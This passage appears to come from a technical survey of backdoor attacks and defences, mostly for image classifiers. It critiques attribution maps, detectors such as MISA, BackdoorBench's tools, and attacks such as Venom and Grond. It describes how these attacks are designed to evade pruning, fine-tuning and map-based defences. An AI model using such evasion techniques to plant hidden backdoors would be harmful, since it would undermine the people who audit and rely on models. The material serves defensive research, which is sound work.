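The selection rule is also why clamping doesn't test the explanation of the split between defences. The rule ignores the four roles and each feature's contribution to the margin, so the clamped features may be quite different from the 60 that Zeng and colleagues sorted. The same rule works on both kinds of attack, which is some evidence against the claim that a single fixed assumption is unlikely to cover both.

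A direct test would clamp the features in one role at a time. If the explanation is right, clamping only the interaction features should disable most dirty-label backdoors and leave most clean-label ones working. Clamping the same number of randomly chosen active features should have little effect on either. Sorting the features again after applying BEEAR or RepGuard would show whether each defence removes the role it supposedly targets. Attribution scores can't replace these experiments, as the last layer of Gaperon showed.

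## Comparing attribution maps across clean, trojaned and defended models

Clamping a feature can show that it matters to a backdoor, but not which part of the input activates it. For an image classifier, an attribution map shows this by giving each region of the image a number for how much it contributed to one class's score. If a trojaned model classifies a dog as a ship because of a white square, the map for "ship" should be bright on the square and dark elsewhere. Readers can easily over-interpret these maps because they look simple.

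### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Grad-CAM, a widely used method, works from the last convolutional layer. Each channel there is a small grid whose cells still roughly correspond to places in the image. For class c, the map is

map_c = enlarge(ReLU(Σₖ w_{k,c} · Aₖ)),

where Aₖ is the grid of channel k. The weight w_{k,c} is the average, over all cells of that grid, of the gradient ∂f_c/∂Aₖ, where f_c is the model's score for the class. It measures how much the score would rise if the channel became slightly more active. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the last step stretches the small grid to the size of the image.

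Suppose a trojaned model has two channels in this layer, each with a 2-by-2 grid. One channel responds to dogs and the other to the white square. For "ship", the dog channel has a weight of −0.5 and the square channel a weight of 1. For "dog", the weights are 1 and −0.5. The photograph has a dog at the top and the square in the bottom right corner.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
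|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog channel | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Square channel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Weighted sum for "ship" | −2 | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| Map for "ship" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Weighted sum for "dog" | 4 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Map for "dog" | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If each class's score is the sum of its four weighted cells, "ship" gets 5 and "dog" gets 2, so the model predicts "ship". Without the square, "ship" gets −3 and "dog" gets 6, so the model predicts "dog".

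The map for "ship" highlights the trigger. The square also lowered the "dog" score by 4 points, but ReLU removed the negative value, so the trigger does not appear in the map for "dog". Grad-CAM shows only the evidence in favour of a class, so an investigator who plots the map for the true class can miss the trigger completely.

The maps are also coarse. In the ResNet-18 usually trained on CIFAR-10, the last convolutional layer outputs a 4-by-4 grid. Each cell covers 64 pixels, and a 3-by-3 trigger fills about a seventh of one cell.

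### Shapley maps

A Shapley map divides a class's score among the regions of the image, much as Guan and colleagues divided the attack success rate among neurons. V(S) is now that score when only the regions in S are visible.

In the invented model the contributions add up, so the values are easy to find. For "ship", the square gets +8 and the two cells with the dog get −2 and −1. These three values sum to the score of 5, and the negative ones stay in the map. For "dog", the square gets −4, which Grad-CAM hid.

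The methods can also disagree when parts of a trigger are redundant. If either half of the square alone raises the probability of "ship" almost to 1, the gradient of that probability is close to zero on both halves, while a Shapley map splits the credit between them.

An exact Shapley map requires the model's score for every combination of visible regions, which means 65,536 scores for a grid of 16 regions. DeepSHAP approximates the values much faster by passing contributions backwards through the network.

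The fill used to replace a hidden region can determine whether a trigger appears in the map at all. If the fill is black, a black trigger gets a value of zero however strongly the model responds to it, because hiding it leaves the image unchanged. Integrated gradients, a related method, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one and multiplies each pixel's total by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black baseline also gives a black trigger a value of zero.

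### Measuring the difference between two maps

The simplest comparison of two maps, M and M′, is their mean absolute difference,

d = (1/n) Σᵢ |Mᵢ − M′ᵢ|,

where n is the number of pixels. In the invented model, adding the square changes one of the four cells in the map for "ship" from 0 to 8. If 8 counts as full brightness, the difference is 25%. For "dog" it is 0%.

This number depends on how the software scales the maps. If it scales each map separately to run from 0 to 1, a faint response looks as bright as a strong one. The number also gives only the size of the change, so a 25% change could be anywhere in the picture.

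When the investigator knows where the trigger is, overlap is more informative. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, take the pixels with the highest values in the map and calculate

trigger recall = (trigger pixels among the highest-valued pixels) / (all trigger pixels).

A map that highlights the correct 64-pixel cell on CIFAR-10 has a recall of 100% for a 3-by-3 trigger, although only 9 of the 64 pixels belong to the trigger. Selecting exactly as many pixels as the trigger contains prevents extra pixels from inflating recall. Recall is useless for a trigger that covers the whole image, because the top 10% of the pixels contain 10% of the trigger whatever the map looks like.

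Both maps must also explain the same class. If each map explains the model's predicted class instead, the investigator compares a "dog" map of the clean photograph with a "ship" map of the triggered one. In the invented model, this raises the difference between the maps from 25% to 44%, and the increase is unrelated to the trigger.

*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compares Grad-CAM maps for a clean and a trojaned traffic-sign classifier, with and without the trigger, for both the true and the target class. In the clean model, adding the trigger hardly changed the map, but switching the class changed it visibly. An investigator who compared maps for different classes could therefore mistake this change for evidence of a backdoor in a clean model. In the trojaned model, the target-class map of a triggered image was centred on the trigger.

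On clean images, the trojaned model's map showed little response for either class. This is odd, because the model classified 96.9% of clean images correctly and must have used something in them. The scaling may be responsible.

Xu and colleagues suspected from the maps that the trigger was driving some neurons to unusually high peaks, so they pruned neurons by peak activation. This lowered the ASR from 81.6% to 48.4% and clean accuracy by 1.7 points. The maps had evidently helped them find only part of the backdoor.

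### TrojanZoo's comparison

Pang and colleagues measured how much the attribution maps of one clean and one trojaned model changed when the trigger was added. They used 100 pairs of clean and triggered images and kept the class fixed.

| | Map for the original class | Map for the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| Trojaned model | 0.63% | 8.52% |

The target-class map changed 71 times as much in the trojaned model as in the clean one, while the original-class map changed about 8 times as much. Grad-CAM, the cited method, would tend to produce this imbalance even if the trigger hurt the original class as much as it helped the target, because ReLU hides evidence against a class.

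Pang and colleagues divide the difference by the image size but do not explain how they scale the maps. If the values run from 0 to 1, a change of 8.52% is equivalent to about a twelfth of the map going from dark to fully bright. Their example maps come from ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, where a 7-by-7 trigger covers 0.1% of the image. Most of the change would then lie outside the trigger, as one would expect when the software enlarges a coarse grid to make the map.

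The gap between 8.52% and 0.12% is large, but it comes from a single pair of models. Using 100 image pairs evens out differences between photographs but not between models. The paper does not name the attack or give a measure of spread. Elsewhere, Pang and colleagues train ten trojaned models for each attack. Doing the same here would have shown whether IMC or the latent backdoor changes the map as much as BadNets does.

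One finding listed in the abstract is that interpretability "significantly improves defense robustness". This experiment compared maps and didn't test a defence, so it better supports the more cautious wording in the body of the paper, that the approach seems promising.

### NeuronInspect and the missing trigger

TrojanZoo includes NeuronInspect, a defence based on attribution maps that Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava proposed in 2019. It makes explanation heatmaps for clean inputs, extracts numerical features from them, and looks for an outlier class. A class's anomaly score is its distance from the median class, divided by the median of all such distances.

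In tests by Pang and colleagues, NeuronInspect's average score for the target class was below the usual threshold of 2 for all eight attacks, ranging from 0.41 for ABE to 1.28 for BadNets. Neural Cleanse scored above 2 for six of these attacks, and ABS did so for all seven that it was scored on. NeuronInspect took 46 seconds per model, while Neural Cleanse took half an hour.

These averages may hide a few successes. For the latent backdoor, the standard deviation (0.87) was about as large as the average (0.86), so one or two of the ten models could have crossed the threshold. The table also has no scores for clean models, so it is unclear whether 1.28 is higher than normal.

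NeuronInspect's failure is compatible with the 8.52% because the large difference appears when the trigger is in the image, and NeuronInspect has only clean images. In the invented model, the square channel is inactive on a clean photograph, so the map for "ship" is zero everywhere, as it would be in a clean model. A real backdoor may leave some trace in clean maps, but this isn't guaranteed.

One way around the problem is to reconstruct the trigger first. Xu and colleagues did this with the search method from Neural Cleanse, and the trojaned model's target-class map also centred on the reconstructed trigger. The comparison then depends on the reconstruction, and IMC had already evaded Neural Cleanse in TrojanZoo.

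### Checking images as they arrive

A detector that runs while the model is in use doesn't have to find the trigger in advance, because an attacker who wants to use the backdoor must eventually submit a triggered image. Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, built such a detector around attribution maps. For each incoming image, MISA does the following:

1. It makes a map for the predicted class, using DeepSHAP.
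2. A one-class support vector machine (SVM), which has learned from the maps of clean images, decides whether the new map is unusual.
3. If it is, MISA cuts out the parts whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the average and pastes them onto 100 clean images from other classes. If at least half of those images switch to the same predicted class, it flags the input.

If the map of the image itself raises no alarm, MISA repeats the procedure on the activations of each later layer in turn.

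Kiourti and colleagues tested it on 409 trojaned models for handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. When the trigger was always in the same place, it caught 97% of triggered images but also flagged 15.5% of clean ones. When the trigger's pattern and position varied, it caught 98.7% of triggered images and flagged 13.8% of clean ones. Which layers were useful depended heavily on the type of trigger.

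| Triggered images caught | Map of the image | Maps of later layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 patch | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| 8-by-8 patch | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Patch in the centre | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| Spread-out trigger | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| Instagram colour filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0% | 98.8% |

An attribution map of the image can reveal a small patch because the patch has a location. A colour filter changes every pixel, so there is no region to cut out and paste elsewhere. Later layers may represent the filter in a few channels, which MISA can transplant. However, channel maps produce more false alarms (14.7% on clean models, compared with 2.8% for image maps) and don't show a person where to look in the photograph. The depth of the layer also mattered a great deal, as it did in the layer tests of Jebreel and colleagues. On 23 traffic-sign models, MISA caught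 98.9% of triggered images using one layer and 0.2% using a later one.

The name MISA refers to "misattributions", the idea that triggered images have abnormal maps. The results are weaker evidence for that idea than they look. Kiourti and colleagues set the SVM so that it could treat up to 70% of clean maps as outliers, and it flagged about 70% of clean images. When they removed the SVM for the 23 traffic-sign models and sent every image to the pasting test, the detection rate rose from 97.8% to 99.4% and false alarms from 12.7% to 19.1%. So most of the detection comes from the pasting test, which intervenes on the model's input or activations, and the map is used to suggest what to paste.

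The remaining false alarms would be a serious problem in deployment. If one image in a thousand had a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 15.5% would produce about 155 false alarms for every triggered image caught. MISA also takes around 91 times as long as an ordinary prediction, compared with 1.3 times for STRIP.

Kiourti and colleagues' comparison with STRIP may help explain why STRIP caught so few BadNets inputs in TrojanZoo. They show superimposed images that their models no longer assign to the target class. In one, the trigger disappears because the second photograph is white where the trigger sits. These examples support the explanation that the trigger no longer determines the prediction, but the paper doesn't count how often this happens. They also found that some images with triggers near the main object had higher entropy than clean ones when superimposed, which is the reverse of what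 STRIP assumes, so no threshold of the usual kind would catch them.

### Attribution to classes the model did not choose

Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, try to find the backdoor from clean inputs alone. They ask which neurons would support a class that the model did not predict. On a clean photograph of a dog, for example, they calculate each penultimate neuron's attribution for "ship". With the simpler of their two attribution methods, this is

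aᵢ · w_{ship,i},

the neuron's activation times its weight for that class. They average it over the clean images and rank the neurons, then repeat this for every class.

The next step tests the ranking by raising the top neurons to twice the layer's highest activation, a few more at a time, and recording how the model's accuracy on clean images falls. If "ship" is the target of a backdoor, raising a handful of neurons should be enough to ruin the accuracy, whereas in a clean model accuracy should fall more gradually. A second network, trained on these curves from known clean and trojaned models, makes the final classification.

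If a backdoor neuron is inactive on clean images, aᵢ in the formula is 0 and the neuron ranks low, however large its weight. Sikka and colleagues therefore rely on backdoor neurons that also respond to ordinary content. They illustrate this with a map of what activates one suspicious neuron, which highlights both the trigger and other parts of the image. Fine-pruning assumes the opposite, that clean inputs rarely activate backdoor neurons. If each method does depend on its assumption, backdoors that fine-pruning removes easily should be hard for counterfactual attribution to find. Testing both methods on the same models would check this.

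The experiments used a set of digit classifiers and three rounds of TrojAI, a collection of clean and trojaned models from a US government contest. The table gives the AUC for the version with integrated gradients. Cassandra is a detector that uses adversarial patterns.

| | Counterfactual attribution | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| TrojAI, round 1 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
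| TrojAI, round 2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI, round 3 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Round 2 was harder because it added colour filters to the patch triggers, used 23 network designs where round 1 had three, and included backdoors that work on only one or two source classes. When Sikka and colleagues split the round 2 models by trigger type, the AUC was 0.83 for patches and 0.65 for filters. The number of source classes mattered more. The AUC was 0.95 when the trigger worked on every class, 0.63 for two classes and 0.55 for one, so the method barely detects backdoors that affect only one class.

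Two things limit how well these results generalize. The second network learns from hundreds of labelled models, and the test models come from the same collection, so a new kind of attack could produce curves unlike those in its training data. The method also assumes that a few neurons encode the trigger. Sikka and colleagues argue for this theoretically, but pruning experiments by Iwahana and colleagues suggested that the pattern is spread over many neurons.

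### Maps before and after a defence

Comparing a trojaned model with its defended version is easier, since the investigator usually has the trigger. Zhu and colleagues used Grad-CAM to make this comparison for FT-SAM. One set of maps uses a CIFAR-10 photograph of a deer with the trigger from each of nine attacks. In the trojaned models, the maps highlight the triggers. After FT-SAM, all the maps highlight the deer's head, which Zhu and colleagues take as proof that the defence has eliminated the backdoor.

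Further images cover four attacks. For BadNets, Blended and SIG, which adds a wave pattern, the maps again move from the trigger to the object. The WaNet result is harder to interpret. The defended models focus more on the object, while the trojaned models show "similar areas of interest in all these images". This could mean that a trojaned model's map looks much the same for every picture, or that it resembles the defended model's map. WaNet warps the whole image, so the map has no trigger region to move away from. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, FT-SAM cut WaNet's ASR from 98.9% to 1.0%, so even a nearly complete change in behaviour may be hard to see in the maps.

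A more basic problem with the maps for the visible triggers is that Zhu and colleagues do not state which class each map explains. If it is the predicted class, the trojaned model's map explains the target class and the defended model's map explains "deer". In the invented model, the map for "ship" is bright on the square and the map for "dog" is bright on the dog, although the weights and the photograph are the same. Switching the class is therefore enough to produce the before-and-after picture without any defence.

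Fixing the target class would solve this problem, but the map still could not show whether a defence had removed the backdoor or only suppressed it. If a defence only set the square channel's weights in the final classifier to zero, the gradient would be zero and the map for "ship" would go dark, just as if the channel had disappeared. This matters for FT-SAM, because the backdoors it had suppressed quickly returned in the relearning tests of Min and colleagues.

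An attribution map can reveal a silenced response if it explains something other than the output. Sikka and colleagues mapped the image regions that activate a single neuron, and an investigator could do the same for the neurons with the highest TAC in a defended model. If those maps were still bright on the square while the target-class map was dark there, the response would have survived in the features without reaching the prediction. The same neurons in the clean model, or in a model retrained on correctly labelled triggered images, could serve as a control.

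### How accurate are the maps?

Attribution maps can be wrong about the model, and normally nobody can check them because the real reason for a prediction is unknown. A backdoor is a rare exception because the investigator knows what caused the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues use this knowledge to grade attribution methods in their benchmark, BackX.

In BackX, Yang and colleagues make an attribution map of the target class for a triggered image, select the highest-valued pixels, and replace only those with the corresponding pixels from the clean original. If the map is accurate, this removes the trigger and the model predicts the correct class again. Older benchmarks delete the selected pixels or fill them with noise, which creates unfamiliar images that can change the prediction for other reasons. Others retrain the network on the altered images, so they no longer test the model the map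 was meant to explain. The mixed images in BackX are much closer to ordinary photographs, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the images aren't perfectly natural.

The benchmark uses visible watermarks and nearly invisible triggers that differ from image to image. It measures trigger recall, the ASR that remains after the replacement, and a score for how far the class scores recover. Write x for the clean image, x′ for the triggered one and x̂ for the repaired one. With y as the true class and t as the target,

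restoration = (f_y(x̂) − f_y(x′)) / (f_y(x) − f_y(x′))
suppression = 1 − (f_t(x̂) − f_t(x)) / (f_t(x′) − f_t(x))
score = restoration² + suppression².

A perfect repair scores 2 and a useless one scores 0. The restoration term is meant to catch maps that lead to a lower target score without bringing back the true class, but the squares in the printed formula weaken this check. If the replacement lowers the true class's score by as much as it should have raised it, restoration is −1 and its square is 1, the same as for a perfect repair.

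Recall and remaining ASR can also disagree when the map is correct. Pang and colleagues found that single-pixel triggers often suffice, so a model trained with a larger patch might depend on only part of it. A map that correctly highlights that part would have low recall, but replacing the highlighted pixels would still disable the attack. Remaining ASR is then the fairer measure because it depends on which pixels the model uses, not on where the attacker put the pattern.

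Yang and colleagues also show that a routine display choice can change what a map highlights. Methods that produce negative values can show either signed or absolute values. The two versions differed noticeably on traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the ambiguity was worst for small images. In the invented model, the Shapley values for "dog" are 4, 2, 0 and −4. The square, at −4, is the least important region if the map uses signed values but ties for the most important if it uses absolute values. Two investigators could disagree about whether the trigger appears in the map while using the same method on the same model.

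BackX covers nine methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. It leaves out SHAP and other methods that hide parts of the input, which Yang and colleagues consider unreliable and computationally demanding. It also leaves out DeepLIFT, on which DeepSHAP builds, so its grades do not apply to the DeepSHAP maps in MISA. Kiourti and colleagues compared DeepSHAP with Grad-CAM on one traffic-sign model with a square trigger. Their method caught every triggered image with DeepSHAP but only 70.7% with Grad-CAM, apparently because the coarse Grad-CAM map cut out ordinary parts of the sign and missed much of the square. The Grad-CAM version also skipped the SVM, but that should have raised its detection rate.

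Adebayo and others (2018) tested attribution methods without a backdoor, by randomising a model's weights or its training labels and checking whether the maps changed. If a map looks the same after the weights have been randomised, it can't be showing what the model learned. Yang and colleagues object that randomising the weights changes the model being examined. This is a fair reason not to use the test to measure accuracy, but failing it still counts against a method. Passing is weak evidence that a method is accurate, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

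All of these checks use models whose maps nobody has tried to falsify. An attacker who controls training could add the map to the training objective, as with CKA, to try to keep the target-class map on the object. Pang and colleagues leave open whether attackers can deceive a defence based on maps. They adapted IMC to evade four other defences, with considerable success, but did not try it against attribution. An investigator who has the trigger can reduce this risk by replacing the highlighted pixels with clean ones, as BackX does. If the model still predicts "ship", the map has missed at least part of what the backdoor uses.

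## Diagnosing one defence with several tools

A target-class map that no longer highlights the white square has at least three possible explanations. The defence may have removed the backdoor or only suppressed it, or the map may fail to show a trigger that still works. Other tools can narrow down the explanations if the investigator applies them to the same models and the tools don't share the same weakness.

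### BackdoorBench and its 18 tools

BackdoorBench collects many of these tools in one place. In January 2024, Wu and colleagues listed 16 attacks, 27 defences and 18 analysis tools, with results for 11,492 attack-defence pairs across several datasets, networks and poisoning rates. In July 2024, they listed 20 attacks, 32 defences and the same number of tools. A journal version followed in August 2025.

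| Tool | Output |
|---|---|
| t-SNE, UMAP | A plot of how one model's features group the images |
| Grad-CAM, Shapley value map | A map of how much each part of the image contributed |
| Frequency saliency map | How much each frequency in the image (coarse shapes or fine texture) contributed |
| Neuron activation | Each neuron's average activation over a batch |
| Trigger activation change | Each neuron's TAC |
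| Activated image | The real images that activate a neuron most |
| Activation distribution | The classes those images come from |
| Feature visualisation | An artificial image that strongly activates a neuron |
| Feature map | A layer's output for one image |
| Lipschitz constant | A limit on how strongly each neuron can react to a small change |
| Loss landscape, Hessian eigenvalues | How sharply the error rises when the weights change |
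| Confusion matrix | Which classes the model mistakes for which |
| Metrics | All the attack and defence scores |
| Image quality | How visible the trigger is |
| Network structure | A diagram of the network |

None of the 18 tools compares the feature spaces of two models, so CKA has to come from another source. The frequency map could help with triggers such as WaNet's warping, which have no single region for Grad-CAM to highlight. Wu and colleagues warn against computing Hessian eigenvalues on triggered images for a defended model. The measure relies on training having minimised the error on those images, and a defence undoes that.

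Wu and colleagues also score robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that a model assigns to their original class. If ASR is 5% and robust accuracy is 60%, the model assigns the other 35% of triggered images to classes that are neither the original nor the attacker's target. They found this remainder smallest on CIFAR-10 and largest on Tiny ImageNet, and link it to the number of classes. However, robust accuracy is easier to interpret when compared with clean accuracy than with 100%, because their clean ResNet-18-type model classifies only 57.8% of Tiny ImageNet correctly without any trigger, so even a perfect defence would leave a remainder of about 42%.

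Later benchmarks extend the approach to other kinds of model. *BackdoorDM* covers nine attacks, four defences and three visualisation tools for image-generating diffusion models. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides eight attack strategies and seven defences for language models.

### One attack at two poisoning rates

Wu and colleagues used their tools to explain the odd result that poisoning more of the training data can make a backdoor easier to remove. Under fine-tuning, and under three defences that include it, ASR first rose with the share of poisoned data and then fell sharply.

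Wu and colleagues examined the label-consistent attack (LC), a clean-label attack, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. Fine-tuning changed the neurons' average response to triggered images much less at 5% than at 10%. Before fine-tuning, the model poisoned at 5% already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, compared with 92% for the model poisoned at 10%. They suggest that the 5% model had little left to learn from those images, so fine-tuning hardly changed its weights or the backdoor they encoded.

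For this attack, the reason may be more specific. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, or 10% of the total. A clean-label attack poisons only the target class, so at a 10% poisoning rate it poisons every image in that class. If the target is "ship", every ship in the training set carries the trigger, and the model may not learn to recognise ships without it. Losing one class in ten would leave an accuracy of about 90%, close to the 92% measured.

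Zhao, Wang and colleagues observed such a loss in their own LC model (*A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks*, 2024). It recognised 1.0% of clean target-class images before fine-tuning and 88.2% afterwards, while ASR fell from 99.5% to 26.6%. Fine-tuning may weaken LC at high poisoning rates because the model has to relearn the target class, though that wouldn't explain the same pattern for dirty-label attacks. A confusion matrix would show whether BackdoorBench's model had lost the class too. A run at 9% poisoning, which leaves 500 clean ship images, would test whether losing the class explains the weakening.

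Counting poisoned images gave a clearer diagnosis of another defence, anti-backdoor learning (ABL). ABL sets aside the training images that the model learns fastest, assuming they are poisoned, and later makes the model unlearn them. Against LC, none of the 500 images it set aside was poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all 500 were when the rate was 10%. The defence failed at 5% because it picked the wrong images, so changing the unlearning step could not have fixed it.

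### Venom: three tools on backdoors that survived

Zhao and colleagues built Venom, which can be added to existing attacks to help them survive defences. It trains the trojaned model to process triggered images with the neurons that a clean model uses to recognise the target class. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19, Venom raised the average ASR after defence from 41.8% to 71.0%, across eight attacks and eight defences. The results for BadNets show how much Venom's effect depends on the defence.

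| Defence | ASR left, BadNets | ASR left, BadNets with Venom | Clean accuracy left, with Venom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.9% | 71.8% | 90.3% |
| I-BAU | 0.9% | 66.7% | 89.4% |
| NAD (learns from a fine-tuned copy) | 27.9% | 79.0% | 89.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | 14.2% | 67.7% | 89.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 32.9% | 76.2% | 90.1% |
| BNP (prunes by activation statistics) | 95.1% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
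| CLP | 34.0% | 3.0% | 73.1% |
| NPD (adds a filtering layer) | 1.3% | 65.5% | 89.9% |

To explain why the backdoors survived, Zhao and colleagues applied three tools. Grad-CAM highlighted the trigger in the original BadNets and input-aware models, but the object in the Venom versions. They also compared the activations of ten neurons important for recognising the target class, using triggered images in the backdoored models and clean images in a clean model. The similarity was fairly low for BadNets and very high with Venom. CKA showed that the deeper layers of the BadNets model differed from those of a clean model, while the Venom model's deeper layers resembled them.

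The three results agree, but together they are weaker evidence than they seem. Venom trains the model to make those neurons' activations similar, so the second result mainly confirms that the training worked. The neuron and CKA comparisons also used different architectures, VGG19 and a ResNet-18-type network respectively. All three results come from models before any defence was applied, so they suggest why a defence might struggle to find the backdoor but don't show how any defence performed.

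The Grad-CAM result is also easy to misread. These models classify most clean images correctly, so the trigger must still be what changes the prediction, and a map that highlights only the object does not show the cause.

In the same study, Zhao and colleagues pruned TrojanNN models by the fine-pruning rule, and removing 60% of the selected layer's neurons eliminated the backdoor. With Venom, ASR stayed near 100% even after they removed 90%. This fits their explanation, because fine-pruning keeps the neurons that clean images activate. The TrojanNN result also suggests that pruning itself helps remove that backdoor, which Pang and colleagues' comparison with plain retraining had left unclear.

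The other intervention counts partly against the explanation. Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack with randomly chosen neurons in place of the important ones. Their survival score, which combines remaining ASR with any damage to clean accuracy, averages 41.1 for the original attacks, 69.7 with Venom and about 58.8 with random neurons. Roughly 60% of the improvement therefore remains without the important neurons, so sharing the clean model's main route to the target class can't fully explain why the attacks survive.

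CLP is the exception in the table. It calculates its score from the weights, so making ten neurons' activations look normal doesn't necessarily affect that score. It reduced the ASR of BadNets with Venom to 3.0%, lower than for plain BadNets, but clean accuracy fell to 73.1%. Perhaps CLP removed channels that the backdoor now shared with ordinary classification. Averaged over all eight attacks, the ASR after CLP was almost the same without Venom (55.2%) as with it (55.1%).

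### Grond: a backdoor without conspicuous neurons

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that attackers have learned to hide triggers in images and in feature space, but that most of their backdoors are still visible in the model's parameters. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who used Grad-CAM to guide pruning in 2019.)

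Their main evidence is TAC. In models backdoored by earlier attacks, a few of the 512 neurons in a late layer had far higher TAC than any neuron in a clean model. Xu and colleagues then removed neurons in order of TAC. For each of ten attacks, they found a threshold at which ASR was low and clean accuracy was still high.

Grond, the attack designed in response, uses a faint pattern over the whole image that exploits features of the target class. During training, it repeatedly weakens channels that stand out. The resulting models had few neurons with unusually high TAC, and removing the neurons with the highest TAC reduced clean accuracy.

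Grad-CAM maps of the Grond model looked like those of a clean model. Xu and colleagues conclude that a defence based on Grad-CAM would fail, though they show only example maps. Grond's trigger, like WaNet's, covers the whole image, so an ordinary-looking map is weak evidence that the backdoor is well hidden. In t-SNE plots, Grond's triggered images mixed with the target class, and mixed more thoroughly when training included the toning-down step. However, t-SNE plots can fail to show a real separation.

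"Visible in the parameters" needs qualifying, because TAC measures activations and requires the trigger. A defender who has only the weights might not see the same neurons. The success rates below, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, show how far the claim holds for the defences in the study. Narcissus is a clean-label attack whose trigger also imitates the target class.

| Attack | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | CLP |
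|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 44.0% | 2.8% | 49.0% |
| Blended | 100% | 99.6% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 92.9% | 24.0% | 97.8% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 99.7% | 98.7% | 22.4% | 99.6% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 94.3% | 80.1% | 87.9% |

The claim explains FT-SAM best. FT-SAM disturbs neurons with large weights, and it brought the ASR of all 12 earlier attacks below 25%. CLP targets outlying channels and brought nine of the 12 below 10%, but it hardly affected Narcissus and Adaptive-Blend. Plain fine-tuning doesn't target conspicuous neurons, and it left five of the 12 with an ASR above 60%. BTI-DBF, which reconstructs the trigger, left three attacks at 100%. A backdoor concentrated in a few neurons can therefore survive a defence that doesn't target those neurons.

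Grond survives CLP partly by design, since its training tones down channels by the same score that CLP uses. FT-SAM is the more informative test. Xu and colleagues trained the attack on an InceptionNeXt network with and without the toning-down step. After FT-SAM, the ASR was 92.0% with the step and 2.4% without it. This is stronger evidence than the TAC plots because the experiment changed the supposed cause and the outcome changed with it.

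The comparison also suggests that Grond survives FT-SAM because of its backdoor, and not just because its trigger is an adversarial pattern, which might fool a model that has no backdoor. If the pattern alone were enough, the trigger should also have worked after FT-SAM in the version without the toning-down step, but it mostly didn't.

The results on a 200-class subset of ImageNet are less clear. AdvDoor, an earlier attack, shares Grond's trigger but lacks its toning-down step. It still survived all three defences that Xu and colleagues tried there, with an ASR of 98.9% after FT-SAM, 61.3% after I-BAU and 100% after CLP. Either its backdoor isn't conspicuous on that dataset, or the trigger works without a backdoor. The trigger's success rate on a clean model would help to decide between these explanations, but Xu and colleagues don't report it.

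The test of the successful TAC pruning was also incomplete, because Xu and colleagues didn't retrain the pruned models. Retraining might have brought the backdoors back, as it did with BadNets after Iwahana and colleagues' pruning.

### Working through one attack and one defence

Suppose fine-tuning has reduced the ASR of the white-square backdoor from 95% to 4%, and an investigator who has the trigger wants to know why. Each step of the diagnosis leaves less to explain in the next, so the order of the steps matters.

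1. Confirm the outcome. Measure ASR, robust accuracy and clean accuracy before and after the defence, class by class. If the model no longer recognises ships, it will rarely answer "ship" to anything. The opposite can happen too. After BNP, Zhao and colleagues' WaNet model with Venom had an ASR of 93.9% but a clean accuracy of 25.9%, so it may have been sending most images to the target class with or without a trigger.
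2. Locate the response to the trigger. Calculate TAC in every layer of the clean, trojaned and defended models, and make attribution maps for "ship" in all three. Note where the trojaned model first reacts more strongly than the clean one, and whether a few neurons or many carry the reaction.
3. Compare the models. Calculate CKA on equal numbers of clean and triggered images. Include a second clean model, to show how much two ordinary training runs differ.
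4. Intervene. Remove the suspected neurons or direction from the trojaned model and check that triggered dogs become dogs again, not merely that they stop being ships. Then copy the trojaned model's activations into the defended model, one layer at a time. If the attack returns, the later layers can still act on the trigger signal, and fine-tuning must have changed something earlier. Finally, retrain the defended model briefly with a few triggered images to see how fast the backdoor comes back.
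5. Repeat with newly trained models, using the explanation to predict the result in advance. If fine-tuning works by weakening three particular channels, it should fail when the investigator holds those channels fixed.

The tools will often disagree, which can be useful. A low ASR with high TAC suggests neurons still respond to the trigger but their response no longer reaches the output, and relearning can test this. A high ASR with an attribution map centred on the object means the map fails to show the trigger. If TAC has no outliers but the attack still works, the response may be spread over many neurons, and the investigator should try removing a direction.

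A defended model may look clean under CKA but relearn the backdoor much faster than a clean model would learn it. In that case the relearning result deserves more weight, because CKA can miss a small feature. The reverse case is harder to judge, since slow relearning doesn't prove that the backdoor was removed either.

### Four controls

Each setting needs several training seeds, because a single model may be unusual. Wu and colleagues note that attack performance often fluctuates a lot when they choose a new random set of poisoned images. After CLP, a dirty-label version of Grond had an ASR of 100% at 5% poisoning, 40.8% at 1% and 97.0% at 0.5%. The dip at 1% could be a real effect or the result of one unusual model, and testing more images on the same three models wouldn't settle which.

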